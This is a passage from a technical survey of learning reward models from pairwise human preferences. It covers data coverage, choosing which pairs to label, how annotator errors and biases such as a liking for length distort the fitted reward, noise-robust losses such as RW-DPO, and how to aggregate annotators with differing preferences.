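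To test connectivity, they kept the reward fixed and varied how often high-reward or low-reward items appeared as the rejected response. Connectivity was about 3.3 when they drew rejected items uniformly, 0.03 when rejected items were almost always low-reward, and 0.006 when they were almost always high-reward. Accuracy was poor at both extremes, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy. This is expected of a worst-case measure, since the badly covered direction may be unrelated to the true reward. In a further experiment, choosing rejected items to maximise connectivity improved accuracy only when margins were large, because label noise was the main obstacle when margins were small.

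Their test on real data is closer to the linear setting. They trained linear heads on frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF (which concerns safety) and SHP (which uses votes on Reddit comments). They tested every head on the same UltraFeedback pairs, with labels from a separate reward model.

| Training data | Average fitted margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
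|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues conclude that good accuracy needs both connectivity and large margins. The two datasets with the lowest connectivity produced the least accurate heads, and SHP produced a more accurate one despite its smaller margins. But the comparison covers only four datasets, which differ in label quality as well as coverage. PKU-SafeRLHF also produced a slightly more accurate head than HH-RLHF, with about a quarter of the connectivity.

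Both measurements are also hard to interpret. The margins are computed from the fitted rewards, so they depend on the length of the fitted reward vector. That length reflects label noise and, with 10,000 pairs and thousands of features, possibly how long training ran. Connectivity should equal 1 when the training and test pairs come from the same distribution, yet UltraFeedback's connectivity with its own test set was only 0.0009. This is probably because the smallest of thousands of estimated eigenvalues belongs to whichever direction that sample happened to cover worst.

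### When a large angle misranks few pairs

When pairs vary unevenly, the share of wrongly ranked pairs depends on the rescaled angle mentioned earlier instead of the angle error itself. For Gaussian pairs with covariance Σ, the share is θ_Σ divided by 180 degrees, where

cos θ_Σ = ŵᵀΣw* / √( (ŵᵀΣŵ)(w*ᵀΣw*) )

In the table below, the pairs in the "uneven" column are Gaussian with the same covariance as the 99% mix, and the pairs in the "even" column vary equally in both features.

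| Hidden vector | Fitted vector | Angle error | Misranked, uneven | Misranked, even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (2, 2) | 27° | 1.6% | 15% |
| (1, 3) | (4, 0) | 72° | 4.8% | 40% |
| (1, −1) | (1.1, −0.9) | 6° | 25% | 3.2% |

The vector (4, 0) gives correctness no weight, yet it misranks fewer than one in twenty of the uneven pairs, because the clearer response is nearly always the more correct one. The last row has a different hidden reward, which might weight detail positively and length negatively. If longer responses are nearly always more detailed, most of the variation between responses cancels out in the true reward. A small error in the weights then adds back enough of that variation to misrank a quarter of the pairs.

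A large angle error can therefore be harmless as long as responses keep differing in the same ways as before, but training a language model against the fitted reward can change how they differ. A response that is one unit clearer and one unit less correct gains 4 points under (4, 0) but loses 2 points of true reward. Training therefore favors the trade-off that was rare in the training pairs, and a test set from the same source would have shown little sign of the problem. If responses came to differ only in this trade-off, the (4, 0) fit would rank every pair wrongly. Zhu and colleagues connect poor coverage with a pattern that Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton reported in 2022, in which the true reward first rises and then falls as training against a reward model continues.

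Developers can check for this danger without collecting labels. For a new pair, xᵀΣ⁻¹x measures the margin's uncertainty, apart from the factor p(1 − p). Under the 99% mix, it is about 4 for x = (1, 1) and 400 for x = (1, −1), so the standard error of the second margin is about ten times as large. A high value indicates that the reward model is extrapolating, but its ranking may still be correct.

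### Choosing the pairs

Generating responses costs little compared with paying people to judge them, so developers can generate many candidates and select the pairs that cover the feature space best. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing the pair with the largest xᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹x, the one that earlier comparisons cover worst.

Statisticians have several standard criteria for choosing a whole set of pairs. An E-optimal design maximises the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, and a D-optimal design maximises the product of all the eigenvalues. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a 1960 theorem by Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz that under a D-optimal design, the largest xᵀΣ⁻¹x among the candidate pairs equals the number of features. In the running example, both criteria select the even mix, which reduces the largest xᵀΣ⁻¹x from 100 to 2. As the earlier table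 shows, this makes the standard error for the difference about seven times smaller at the same labelling cost.

Ranking more responses per prompt is only a partial substitute. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, but these pairs span at most three independent directions, because the difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that the standard criteria reduce uncertainty about margins whose sign is already clear. If a margin lies between 2 and 6, the interval is wide, but the ranking is settled. If it lies between −0.1 and 0.3, the interval is narrow and the ranking is still open. Their simpler algorithm therefore updates the fit after each label and next asks about the pair with the largest value of

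half-width of the confidence interval − |estimated margin|

Zhao and Jun prove that this can save many labels. In their example, each of d pairs tests a single feature, and every weight is 1 except the last, which is a small ε. A method that uses only interval widths needs on the order of d/ε² labels, because it keeps refining its estimate of every weight until the smallest one is clear. Their method needs on the order of d + 1/ε². For 100 features and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 10,000 and 200 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also report better results than existing methods on real preference datasets.

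Their goal is to rank a fixed pool of pairs correctly, which is not the same as recovering the direction. Once every pair in the pool has a clear winner, refining a weight further does not serve that goal, even if a later language model produces responses for which that weight matters. Their other algorithm, which comes with a guarantee on the number of labels, has the further drawback that it must collect a fresh set of labels at the end, because its confidence bound does not hold if the choice of pairs depends on earlier answers.

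Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose pairs according to the language model that the labels will eventually train. Their analysis covers direct preference optimisation. They prove that the trained model's shortfall from the best achievable result is, up to constants, at least and at most

trace(J Σ⁻¹) / n

where J measures how strongly the model's behaviour responds to a change in each direction of the weights. The best design minimises this trace, so it spends more labels on directions that affect behaviour more.

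In the running example, if behaviour is equally sensitive to both directions, the trace is proportional to 202 for the 99% mix and to 8 for the even one, so the 99% mix needs about 25 times as many labels. If only the sum of the weights affected behaviour, the values would be 2 and 4, and the 99% mix would be the better choice. The exact matrices depend on the unknown reward, so Han and colleagues calculate them using the model as it was before preference training. They prove that this works nearly as well as using the exact matrices when that model is close enough to the ideal one. No design helps if the candidates for a prompt are near-duplicates, because none of the available pairs covers the missing directions.

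Han and colleagues compared their design with others in a simulation with 12 features, 200 prompts and 16 candidate responses per prompt. Their design's shortfall was 4–44% smaller than with a D-optimal method and 58–61% smaller than with a method that selects pairs using the current model's estimated rewards. In related simulations, drawing pairs in proportion to the original model's probabilities did poorly. The common practice of labelling whatever responses the model produces may therefore work poorly, because when a model strongly favours a few responses, the others are almost never compared.

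They also trained real language models, using an arbitrary selection of pairs as the baseline rather than a competing design. With GPT-2-large and film reviews, they selected 175 comparisons from a pool of 1,000 prompts, and in a second test they selected one pair from eight responses to each of 175 prompts. Both selections gave a better balance between positive sentiment and closeness to the original model. With Pythia-2.8B, they selected half or 60% of the HH-RLHF training pairs, and GPT-4.1 chose the resulting model's responses more often at every sampling temperature they tried. HH-RLHF supplies only two responses per prompt, so that experiment tested which prompts to label, not which responses to compare.

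## Errors that depend on the pair: when noise turns the direction

Well-chosen pairs reduce the sampling error, but the estimate still converges to the vector that best fits the labels. With Gaussian features, random flips at a constant rate do not change that vector's direction. Real annotators' error rates vary from pair to pair because they hesitate over close pairs, rush through obvious ones and sometimes favour a response for its length or format. Whether such errors change the fitted direction depends mainly on which property of the pair they vary with.

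### Errors that follow the margin

Suppose that the chance of an error depends only on the true margin. The recorded win rate of A is then some function G of w* · x, which need not always increase. For Gaussian features, the earlier proof still shows that the fitted vector is a multiple of w*. The multiple has the same sign as the average slope of G, which by Stein's identity is also the sign of the correlation between the labels and the margins. The fit therefore points in the right direction if the labels favor the better response more than half the time, with each pair weighted by the size of its margin.

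The table shows what this condition means when the better response always wins before any errors. In each of the last three rows, 30% of the labels are wrong.

| Labels reversed | Correct labels | Correlation with the margin, relative to error-free labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.00 |
| A random 30% | 70% | 0.40 |
| The closest 30% of pairs | 70% | 0.86 |
| The most lopsided 30% of pairs | 70% | −0.17 |

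Label errors do little harm on the closest pairs, but on the most lopsided pairs they can reverse the fitted vector, so that it ranks every pair wrongly. Reversing the labels on only the most lopsided 24% of pairs brings the correlation to zero. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, expect annotators to mislabel similar responses more often than distinct ones, which is the less harmful pattern.

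When the features are not Gaussian, margin-dependent errors can also change the direction of the fitted vector. In the earlier design, each pair differs by one unit in either clarity or correctness, and the hidden vector is (1, 3). If careless annotators flip 20% of the labels on the obvious correctness pairs and none on the clarity pairs, the fit converges to (1, 1.22). This is 21 degrees from the true direction, compared with 7 degrees when they flip 20% of all labels.

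### Wu's swaps of close and lopsided pairs

Wu ran an experiment that should test this contrast. Besides the random swaps described earlier, Wu swapped the labels of either the 30% of training pairs with the highest margins or the 30% with the lowest, and trained both DeBERTa and Gemma on the altered data. According to the linear Gaussian theory, the high-margin swaps should have been very harmful and the low-margin swaps almost harmless.

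Wu reports the opposite pattern, in which swapping the labels on low-margin pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while swapping those on high-margin pairs left it largely intact. DeBERTa models trained with low-margin swaps ranked 40% of the test pairs differently from the clean models, compared with 23% for high-margin swaps, 20% for random swaps at the same rate and 44% for random swaps of half the labels.

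Wu suggests that a reward model learns disproportionately from close pairs. These pairs do carry much of the information about direction, but that does not explain the damage from label errors, because swapping the labels on a close pair changes the data only slightly. If the better response wins 52% of the time, swapping the labels lowers this to 48%.

A better explanation would depend on how Wu measured the margin, but the paper does not specify which model's scores ranked the pairs or whether the ranking used the sign of the margin. If Wu ranked pairs by absolute margin, the table above applies. Elsewhere the paper defines the margin as the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, which is negative when the model scores the rejected response higher. If Wu ranked pairs by this signed margin, using scores from a clean model, the lowest 30% would be mostly pairs with negative margins.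 Swapping their labels would make them match the model's ranking and should have strengthened the model's signal.

Neither reading produces the reported order. Scores unrelated to the true reward would not produce it either, because both treatments would then act like random swaps. If the two groups' names had been mixed up, most of the pattern would make sense, but the milder treatment would still have changed slightly more rankings than random swaps did, when it should have changed fewer. The experiment is weak evidence that errors on close pairs are especially harmful until someone repeats it with a stated definition of margin.

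### A liking for length

Errors that lean towards another feature are a different matter. Add length to the running example as a third feature, and suppose that length has no value in itself, so that the hidden vector is (1, 3, 0). The annotators are nevertheless drawn to long responses, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the vector (1, 3, 1.5). The logistic fit converges to the vector behind the choices, and its angle error is given by

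cos θ = 10 / (√10 × √12.25) ≈ 0.904, so θ ≈ 25 degrees

If the features vary independently and equally, this fit misranks 14% of pairs. A response that is three units longer and one unit less correct than its rival has a hidden margin of −3, but the annotators choose it 82% of the time.

More data do not reduce this error. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 comparisons cuts the sampling error around (1, 3, 1.5) from about 2 degrees to about 0.2, but that vector is still 25 degrees from the hidden one. Neither Gaussian features nor better coverage helps.

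The labels cannot reveal the problem, because annotators who truly value length at 1.5 per unit would make exactly the same choices. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* shows more generally that if a bias adds a fixed amount to the score of each response, as a taste for familiar formats or concise answers might, then Bradley–Terry scores fit the choices perfectly but include the bias as if it were reward. The predicted probabilities match the real ones, and accuracy on new labels from the same annotators is as high as it can be. Any test that uses only those labels would favour (1, 3, 1.5) over the hidden vector.

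A developer who believes that length is a bias can fit all three weights and then set the third to zero, which recovers (1, 3, 0) exactly in this example. But if readers value length because longer answers contain details they need, the true vector is (1, 3, 1.5), and deleting the weight creates the same 25-degree error. The comparisons can't distinguish these two cases, so the developer has to use other information to decide whether to delete the weight.

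Leaving length out of the model from the start works less well than including it and deleting its weight afterwards. Suppose that features are Gaussian and that length and correctness have a correlation of 0.5. In a model with only clarity and correctness, the weight on correctness then includes part of the effect of length, so the fit points along (1, 3.75) instead of (1, 3), an error of 3.5 degrees.

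The error in the direction comes from annotators favouring longer responses. Annotators could instead make more mistakes when two responses differ greatly in length, but favour the longer one no more often than the shorter one. With independent Gaussian features, these mistakes balance out, so length gets no weight and the direction survives. Luo and colleagues report that the direction also survives in simulations where the flip rate rises along a feature unrelated to the reward. This protection disappears when the feature differences have a skewed distribution.

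### When people overlook a difference

People may split nearly evenly between two responses because the responses are about equally good, or because people miss a large difference in quality. The second case could be common when one response contains a subtle factual error. A fitted Bradley–Terry model represents both cases as a small reward gap.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* multiplies each reward difference by an attention factor. If annotators notice only a third of every difference in correctness but all of every difference in clarity, their choices follow (1, 1) instead of (1, 3). Like the error from the liking for length, this 27-degree error can't be detected from the labels.

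When attention varies from pair to pair, the fit can rank a worse response above a better one. In the paper's example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and people compare each pair equally often. They notice the difference between B and C easily and the other two differences poorly. The table shows one version of the example, with fitted scores of 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C.

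| Comparison | True margin | Actual win rate | Win rate under the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 88% | 75% |

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* stresses that the majority favours the better response in every pair, yet the fit ranks B above A. The fit raises B's score because B beats C easily, and lowers A's because A beats C only narrowly. These two comparisons outweigh the direct comparison of A with B. If people compared A with B much more often than the other pairs, the fit would rank them correctly. The choice of pairs therefore affects the fitted ranking as well as its precision.

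Unlike a preference for length, this failure is detectable from the win rates. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C must sum to the log-odds of A over C. Here they sum to 2.4, but the log-odds of A over C are 0.4, so no set of scores can fit all three win rates.

The paper looks for such inconsistencies in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, it keeps 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. Circular patterns account for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulated votes that follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly. In 0.8% of the simulations, the share was as large as the one in the real votes. The estimated excess was largest for coding prompts, where judging an answer may take more attention.

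The evidence that no single set of scores fits these votes is fairly strong, but limited attention is only one possible reason. Combining votes from many people on many prompts can produce circular patterns by itself. The misfit is also small, with the best set of scores losing about 0.0013 bits per comparison after a correction for sampling noise.

Low attention also makes labels less informative. To tell a margin of +δ from −δ with an error rate of at most α, any test needs at least

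n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (a²δ²)

labels, where a is the attention factor. For a margin of 3, an attention factor of 0.1 and an error rate of 5%, this is 36 labels. With an attention factor of 0.01 it is 3,600. Asking more people the same question is then a poor substitute for helping them see the difference, for example by giving them more time or better information.

### Judging decisions instead of rewards

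In robotics and games, people often compare short clips of behaviour. Developers usually assume that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. Their measure is regret, which for a clip with predictable outcomes is

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end))

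Here V is the largest total reward an agent can still earn from a given state. Regret is zero if every action in the clip is optimal and positive otherwise. A person who judges by regret prefers the first of two clips with probability σ(regret of the second − regret of the first).

For example, an agent might receive a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. The first clip ends three steps from the goal and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. People who judge by regret therefore choose the first clip 98% of the time.

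We then fit the usual model to those choices, with the number of steps and the number of steps away from the goal as features. The hidden vector is (−1, 0). Both clips have the same number of steps, so the data don't constrain the first weight, and a slight penalty on large weights sets it to zero. The second weight becomes −2 because that value fits the choices. The fitted vector (0, −2) is at right angles to the hidden one. An agent trained on it in the same task would still head for the goal, so the error might become visible only when someone reads the weights as a description of what people value.

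Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based choices, covering all pairs of clips, determine a reward with the same optimal behaviour as the true one, even if the choices contain no noise. The summed-reward model lacks this guarantee when choices are noiseless, when episodes can have different lengths or when each clip contains only one step. They also collected human preferences in a grid-world driving task. The regret model predicted these preferences better than the summed-reward model did, and it led to behaviour that matched people's interests more closely.

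The regret model makes a demanding assumption too, that people recognise optimal behaviour. The two models coincide when both clips start in the same state, have predictable outcomes and run to the end of the task. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions, so the distinction matters more for robot clips or unfinished work than for ordinary chat responses.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

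If developers know the flip rate, they can change the loss so that the flips cancel on average. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, propose the debiased loss

L̂ = [ (1 − η) L(label as recorded) − η L(label reversed) ] / (1 − 2η)

where L is the ordinary logistic loss on one record. To check that it works, write L₊ for the loss on the true label and L₋ for the loss on its reverse. The recorded label is true with probability 1 − η and reversed with probability η. In the average over these two cases, L₋ appears once with weight −η(1 − η) and once with weight +η(1 − η), so it cancels. What remains is L₊ multiplied by [(1 − η)² − η²] / (1 − 2η), which equals 1.

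For a pair with a margin of 3, the ordinary loss is 0.05 on the true label and 3.05 on its reverse. At a flip rate of 20%, the debiased loss is −0.95 if the recorded label is true and 4.05 if it is flipped. The average of these, weighted by 80% and 20%, is 0.05, the same as the ordinary loss on the true label.

In the linear model the formula simplifies, because reversing a label raises its loss by exactly w · x:

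L̂ = L − ( η / (1 − 2η) ) w · x

The correction therefore adds a pull along each record's feature difference, x. At a flip rate of 20%, this pull is one third of x, whatever the current weights. It offsets the pull of the flipped labels, which would otherwise shorten the weight vector.

The correction can also restore the direction when the features are not Gaussian. In the one-feature design, a uniform 20% flip rate turned the fit to (0.57, 1.22), and the debiased loss brings it back to (1, 3). However, the correction increases the sampling error. Chowdhury and colleagues bound the resulting language model's shortfall in reward by a constant times √(d/n) / (1 − 2η), assuming that the data cover the features well.

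The guarantee requires that every pair have the same flip rate and that this rate be known. If the assumed rate is too high, the loss can break down. For example, if a developer assumes 20% flips, the expected recorded win rate can be at most 80%. If the more correct response wins 85% of the recorded comparisons, no true win rate fits the data, and the weight on correctness grows without limit. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the rate by cross-validation, which, like any method of estimating the flip rate, requires pairs with large margins.

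A popular alternative, label smoothing, adds the two losses instead of subtracting them:

(1 − η) L(label as recorded) + η L(label reversed)

Label smoothing discourages overconfident predictions, but it does not undo flips. If 20% of the labels are flipped and the developer smooths by 20%, the expected loss is the same as for plain labels with a 32% flip rate. In simulations by Luo and colleagues with 20% random flips, the smoothed fit's error was 61% of the hidden vector's length, compared with 56% for the plain fit and 30% for the debiased fit.

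Results with language models are mixed. Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback comparisons with 30% of the labels flipped, and measured how often a separate reward model preferred its responses to those of a model trained on the original labels. The win rate was 34.5% with the plain loss and 40.0% with the debiased loss. Nishimori and colleagues found no benefit from the debiased loss with a 3-billion-parameter model, even though they supplied the true flip rate. With 40% flips on UltraFeedback, models trained with the two losses had win rates of 55.5% and 55.2% against reference responses.

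### Losses that do not need the flip rate

Nishimori and colleagues avoid the need to know the flip rate by using a symmetric loss, one for which

ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K

for some constant K, where z is the fitted margin of the chosen response over the rejected one. An example is the sigmoid loss, ℓ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(z)), which falls from 1 to 0 as z increases. With random flips, the expected loss is

(1 − η) ℓ(z) + η ℓ(−z) = (1 − 2η) ℓ(z) + ηK

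The flips only rescale the loss and add a constant, so the best reward stays the same for any flip rate below one half and any distribution of features. The logistic loss does not have this property, because the sum of its values at margins m and −m grows with the size of m.

The method cannot recover the size of the reward, because once a weight vector ranks the pairs correctly, making it longer keeps lowering the sigmoid loss. Nishimori and colleagues show that symmetric losses preserve the ranking of responses but cannot recover the choice probabilities. The sigmoid loss is also not convex, so training can stop at a poor solution. The unhinged loss, ℓ(z) = 1 − z, is convex, but minimizing it with a limit on the length of the weight vector gives the averaging estimator again, with the same error when features are correlated.

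They tested these losses by training a neural network to tell which of two handwritten digits was larger. The training set had 10,000 pairs with Bradley–Terry labels, some of which were also flipped at random. The table shows the network's accuracy on new pairs.

| Loss | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Unhinged | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
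| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |

The sigmoid loss did much better than the logistic loss on flipped labels. Training ran for a hundred passes through the data, long enough for a network to memorise wrong labels, so the gap may reflect overfitting as well as the wrong link function. With language models, the advantage was smaller and partly unrelated to flips. On UltraFeedback, the sigmoid loss raised the win rate from 60.3% to 63.3% with no added flips and from 55.5% to 60.7% with 40% of labels flipped.

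Nishimori and colleagues extend their result to errors that favour one position, as when annotators wrongly choose the first response more often than the second. If the order is random, such errors average out to a uniform flip rate. They also mention annotators who favour GPT-4's responses over those of an older model regardless of quality. That bias does not average out if the two models write differently. Suppose the newer model's response is better in 40% of pairs, and annotators wrongly choose it in 40% of the others. It then wins 64% of the comparisons, and features typical of its style gain weight when they should lose it. A symmetric loss does not protect against this, because the error rate depends on the content of the pair. Nishimori and colleagues list such content-dependent noise as a limitation.

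### Predicting which labels are wrong

Another approach is to model the flip rate itself. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let each pair have its own flip rate η(x), which they predict with a second logistic regression. Its inputs are the responses' lengths, how probable the language model finds them, and their estimated rewards. The loss on a record is then

−log[ (1 − η(x)) p + η(x)(1 − p) ]

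where p is the probability of the recorded choice before any flip. Training alternates between the flip model and the reward. Records with a flip rate near one half have almost no influence, and those with a higher rate pull the reward in the opposite direction.

Xu and colleagues prove that this loss recovers the clean solution if the flip rates are right, and that the flip model converges quickly if the choice probabilities are right. Because each proof assumes that the other model is already right, neither shows that the alternating procedure finds both from a poor start. In their tests, the order of training made a large difference. On one dataset with 20% flips, accuracy was between 77% and 85% when training alternated between the two models from the start, and between 97% and 99% when the flip model was trained before alternation began.

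With 40% of the UltraFeedback labels flipped, Xu and colleagues' model based on Llama-3.1-8B ranked 79% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 67% for the best competing method. But they created the flips with a logistic model that used the same kind of features as their own flip model, and reversed every pair whose score exceeded a threshold. Their flip model therefore had roughly the right form, even though they limited it to length features. When they added no flips, leaving only the errors already in the dataset, a smaller model's accuracy was 73%, against 71% for the runner-up, and its win rate was no better.

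A flip model cannot represent the preference for length described above. Under the hidden vector, a response that is one unit more correct and one unit longer than the other wins 95% of the time, but annotators who like length choose it 99% of the time. Flips can only lower a win rate of 95%, so no flip rate can raise it to 99%. The features that Xu and colleagues use also include only the average length and the size of the difference, not which response is longer. Their model can therefore learn that annotators err more on certain pairs, but not that they favor the longer response.

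### A weight for every comparison

RW-DPO, the method that Luo and colleagues published in October 2026, does not need to know what the errors depend on. It gives each comparison a reliability weight c between 0 and 1 and assumes that the recorded label has probability

c p + (1 − c)(1 − p)

A weight of 1 leaves the label as given, one half removes its influence, and 0 reverses it. If every label's weight were free, any reward could fit the data, so the method penalizes weights below 1. It starts from an ordinary fit, lowers the weights of labels that the fit contradicts by more than a chosen cutoff, then fits the reward again and repeats. All other labels keep a weight of exactly 1.

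A single label can reveal only so much about whether someone flipped it. Suppose that the true reward is known and that a label is equally likely to be flipped or not. The best rule is to call the label flipped if it favours the worse response. Luo and colleagues show that even this rule is wrong with probability

1 / (1 + exp(|margin|))

which is simply how often the worse response wins without any flip. The error is 50% at a margin of 0, 27% at a margin of 1, 5% at a margin of 3 and 0.7% at a margin of 5. When flips are rarer, the evidence must be stronger. At a flip rate of 10%, a label that favours the worse response is more likely to be flipped than genuine only if the margin exceeds log 9 ≈ 2.2.

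Finding every flipped label in a dataset of n comparisons requires every pair to have a margin of at least about log n, which is 12 for the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. With Gaussian features and a hidden vector of (1, 3), fewer than one pair in 6,000 has a margin that large, so no method can find every flip in a realistic dataset from one label per pair. The missed flips are mostly on close pairs, where they distort the length of the estimated vector but have little effect on its direction.

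Luo and colleagues compared the methods on simulated linear rewards with three patterns of flips. In the feature-dependent pattern, the flip rate rises with a feature unrelated to the reward, and the features are skewed. In the clear-cut pattern, flips affect 5% or 10% of all labels and occur only at margins of at least 3.5. The table shows average angle errors, and its first two columns cover flip rates from 10% to 40%.

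| Method | Random flips | Feature-dependent flips | Clear-cut flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic fit | 21.9° | 33.9° | 8.6° |
| Debiased loss | 21.9° | 33.9° | 8.4° |
| RW-DPO | 21.7° | 32.4° | 5.3° |
| Logistic fit with all flips undone | 8.6° | 8.8° | 4.5° |

As Luo and colleagues remark, robust methods can improve the scale and the predicted probabilities but not the direction when flips are random and features are Gaussian. The error in RW-DPO's estimate was 38% of the hidden vector's length, compared with 63% for the plain fit, but no method changed the angle by more than about half a degree.

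The feature-dependent flips changed the vector's direction, and RW-DPO removed only a small part of the error. At a flip rate of 10%, its angle error was 14 degrees, compared with 16 for the plain fit. At 40%, both were off by about 58 degrees. The debiased loss made no difference to the angle, as expected, because it treats every pair alike.

Clear-cut flips are the favourable case because a wrong label on a lopsided pair is easy to recognise. RW-DPO flagged 95% of these flips and fewer than 1% of the correct labels, and removed most of the extra angle error. A much simpler method that discards the worst-fitting labels did almost as well, with an error of 5.4 degrees. Luo and colleagues tuned all of the methods on a fifth of the comparisons, for which they supplied correct labels that developers often lack.

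In the language-model experiment, RW-DPO's win rate against the model trained on the original labels was 53% with no added flips, 53% with 10% of the labels flipped, and 55% with 30% flipped. Part of its advantage must therefore come from something other than undoing the added flips, such as reducing the influence of errors that were already in UltraFeedback. At most half of the labels it flagged were ones that Luo and colleagues had flipped. For this experiment, they chose settings that reduce the weight of a suspicious label but never reverse it.

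RW-DPO's guarantee for the direction requires an initial fit that points roughly the right way. Luo and colleagues describe how a minority of errors can prevent this. In the length example, suppose annotators always choose the response that (1, 3, 1.5) ranks higher. Only 14% of their labels are wrong, but the initial fit points along (1, 3, 1.5). No label contradicts that direction, so RW-DPO doesn't lower any weight and stays close to the biased vector.

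## Annotators who want different things

In the examples so far, one reward vector was correct and the labels deviated from it. But a preference dataset pools many people's choices, and two careful annotators can weigh clarity against correctness differently without either making a mistake. If each annotator i has their own reward vector wᵢ, no single hidden vector produced the labels, and someone has to decide what the fit should recover.

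### The average as a target

One candidate is the population average, w̄ = E[wᵢ]. The economist John Harsanyi gave a classic argument for it in 1955. He showed that if individuals and society both rank gambles in line with the standard axioms of rational choice, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The weights are equal if we also require that society treat people alike.

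*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) adds an argument specific to choice data. An annotator's choices don't determine their offset, a constant added to all their rewards, so a sensible target should not depend on it. Suppose one annotator gives response P a reward of 3 and response Q a reward of 1, while a second gives P 0 and Q 1. A rule that ranks responses by their lower reward favours Q, by 1 to 0. Adding 10 to all of the second annotator's rewards changes none of their choices, but the same rule then favours P, by 3 to 1. The average favours P both times. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum (plus a constant) gives a ranking that doesn't depend on the offsets, among rules that score a response from its own rewards alone.

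The length, or scale, of an annotator's fitted vector measures the strength of their reward relative to their own noise. If two people have the same rewards but one is twice as noisy, the noisier person's vector is half as long and counts half as much in the average. Averaging therefore requires either assuming that everyone is equally noisy or finding another way to compare the strength of preferences between people. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes equal noise.

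Averaging also faces a moral objection, because it can accept a large loss for a few people in exchange for a small gain for many. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) instead minimises the largest regret of any group, meaning its shortfall from the best result it could have had. Regret is a difference between two rewards for the same group, so the offsets cancel here too. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) aims for a model whose behaviour reflects each group's share of the population. Of these targets, the average is the closest counterpart of the hidden reward vector, because it is also a single vector with one direction.

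### What the pooled fit converges to

Developers usually pool all the labels and fit one vector. With Gaussian feature differences, Stein's identity shows where that leads, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *The Sign Estimator*, point out. The moment equation from the single-annotator case becomes

E[σ′(w · x)] w = E[sᵢ wᵢ], where sᵢ is the average of σ′(wᵢ · x) over pairs

The fitted vector is thus a multiple of a weighted average of the annotators' vectors, in which annotator i has weight sᵢ. The slope σ′ is the factor p(1 − p) from the Fisher information, which is close to zero when a choice is nearly certain. Annotators with strong preferences make many nearly certain choices, so they get less weight. With features of unit variance, the weight is 0.207 for an annotator whose vector has length 1, 0.151 for length 2 and 0.064 for length 6.

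In the running example, suppose that half of the annotators care only about clarity, with the vector (2, 0), and half only about correctness, with (0, 6). Their average is (1, 3), but the pooled fit points along

0.151 × (2, 0) + 0.064 × (0, 6) ≈ (0.30, 0.38)

which is 20 degrees away. More labels don't reduce this error. The second group's preferences are three times as strong, yet its pull on the fit is only 1.26 times as large. No annotator's pull can exceed 0.40, however long their vector, so the pooled fit comes fairly close to one person, one vote. It does recover the average direction if all the vectors have the same length.

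A similar result holds without Gaussian features if every response has a free score of its own. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the Bradley–Terry fit then ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. At the minimum of the loss, each response's predicted wins must add up to its actual wins:

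Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a beats b)

The left side rises with r(a), so a response with more wins gets a higher score. Borda count can differ from the average reward. Shirali and colleagues show this with an example in which three equally common types of reader rate summaries of different lengths.

| Summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average reward | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
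| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count, because two of the three annotator types slightly prefer it in each comparison.

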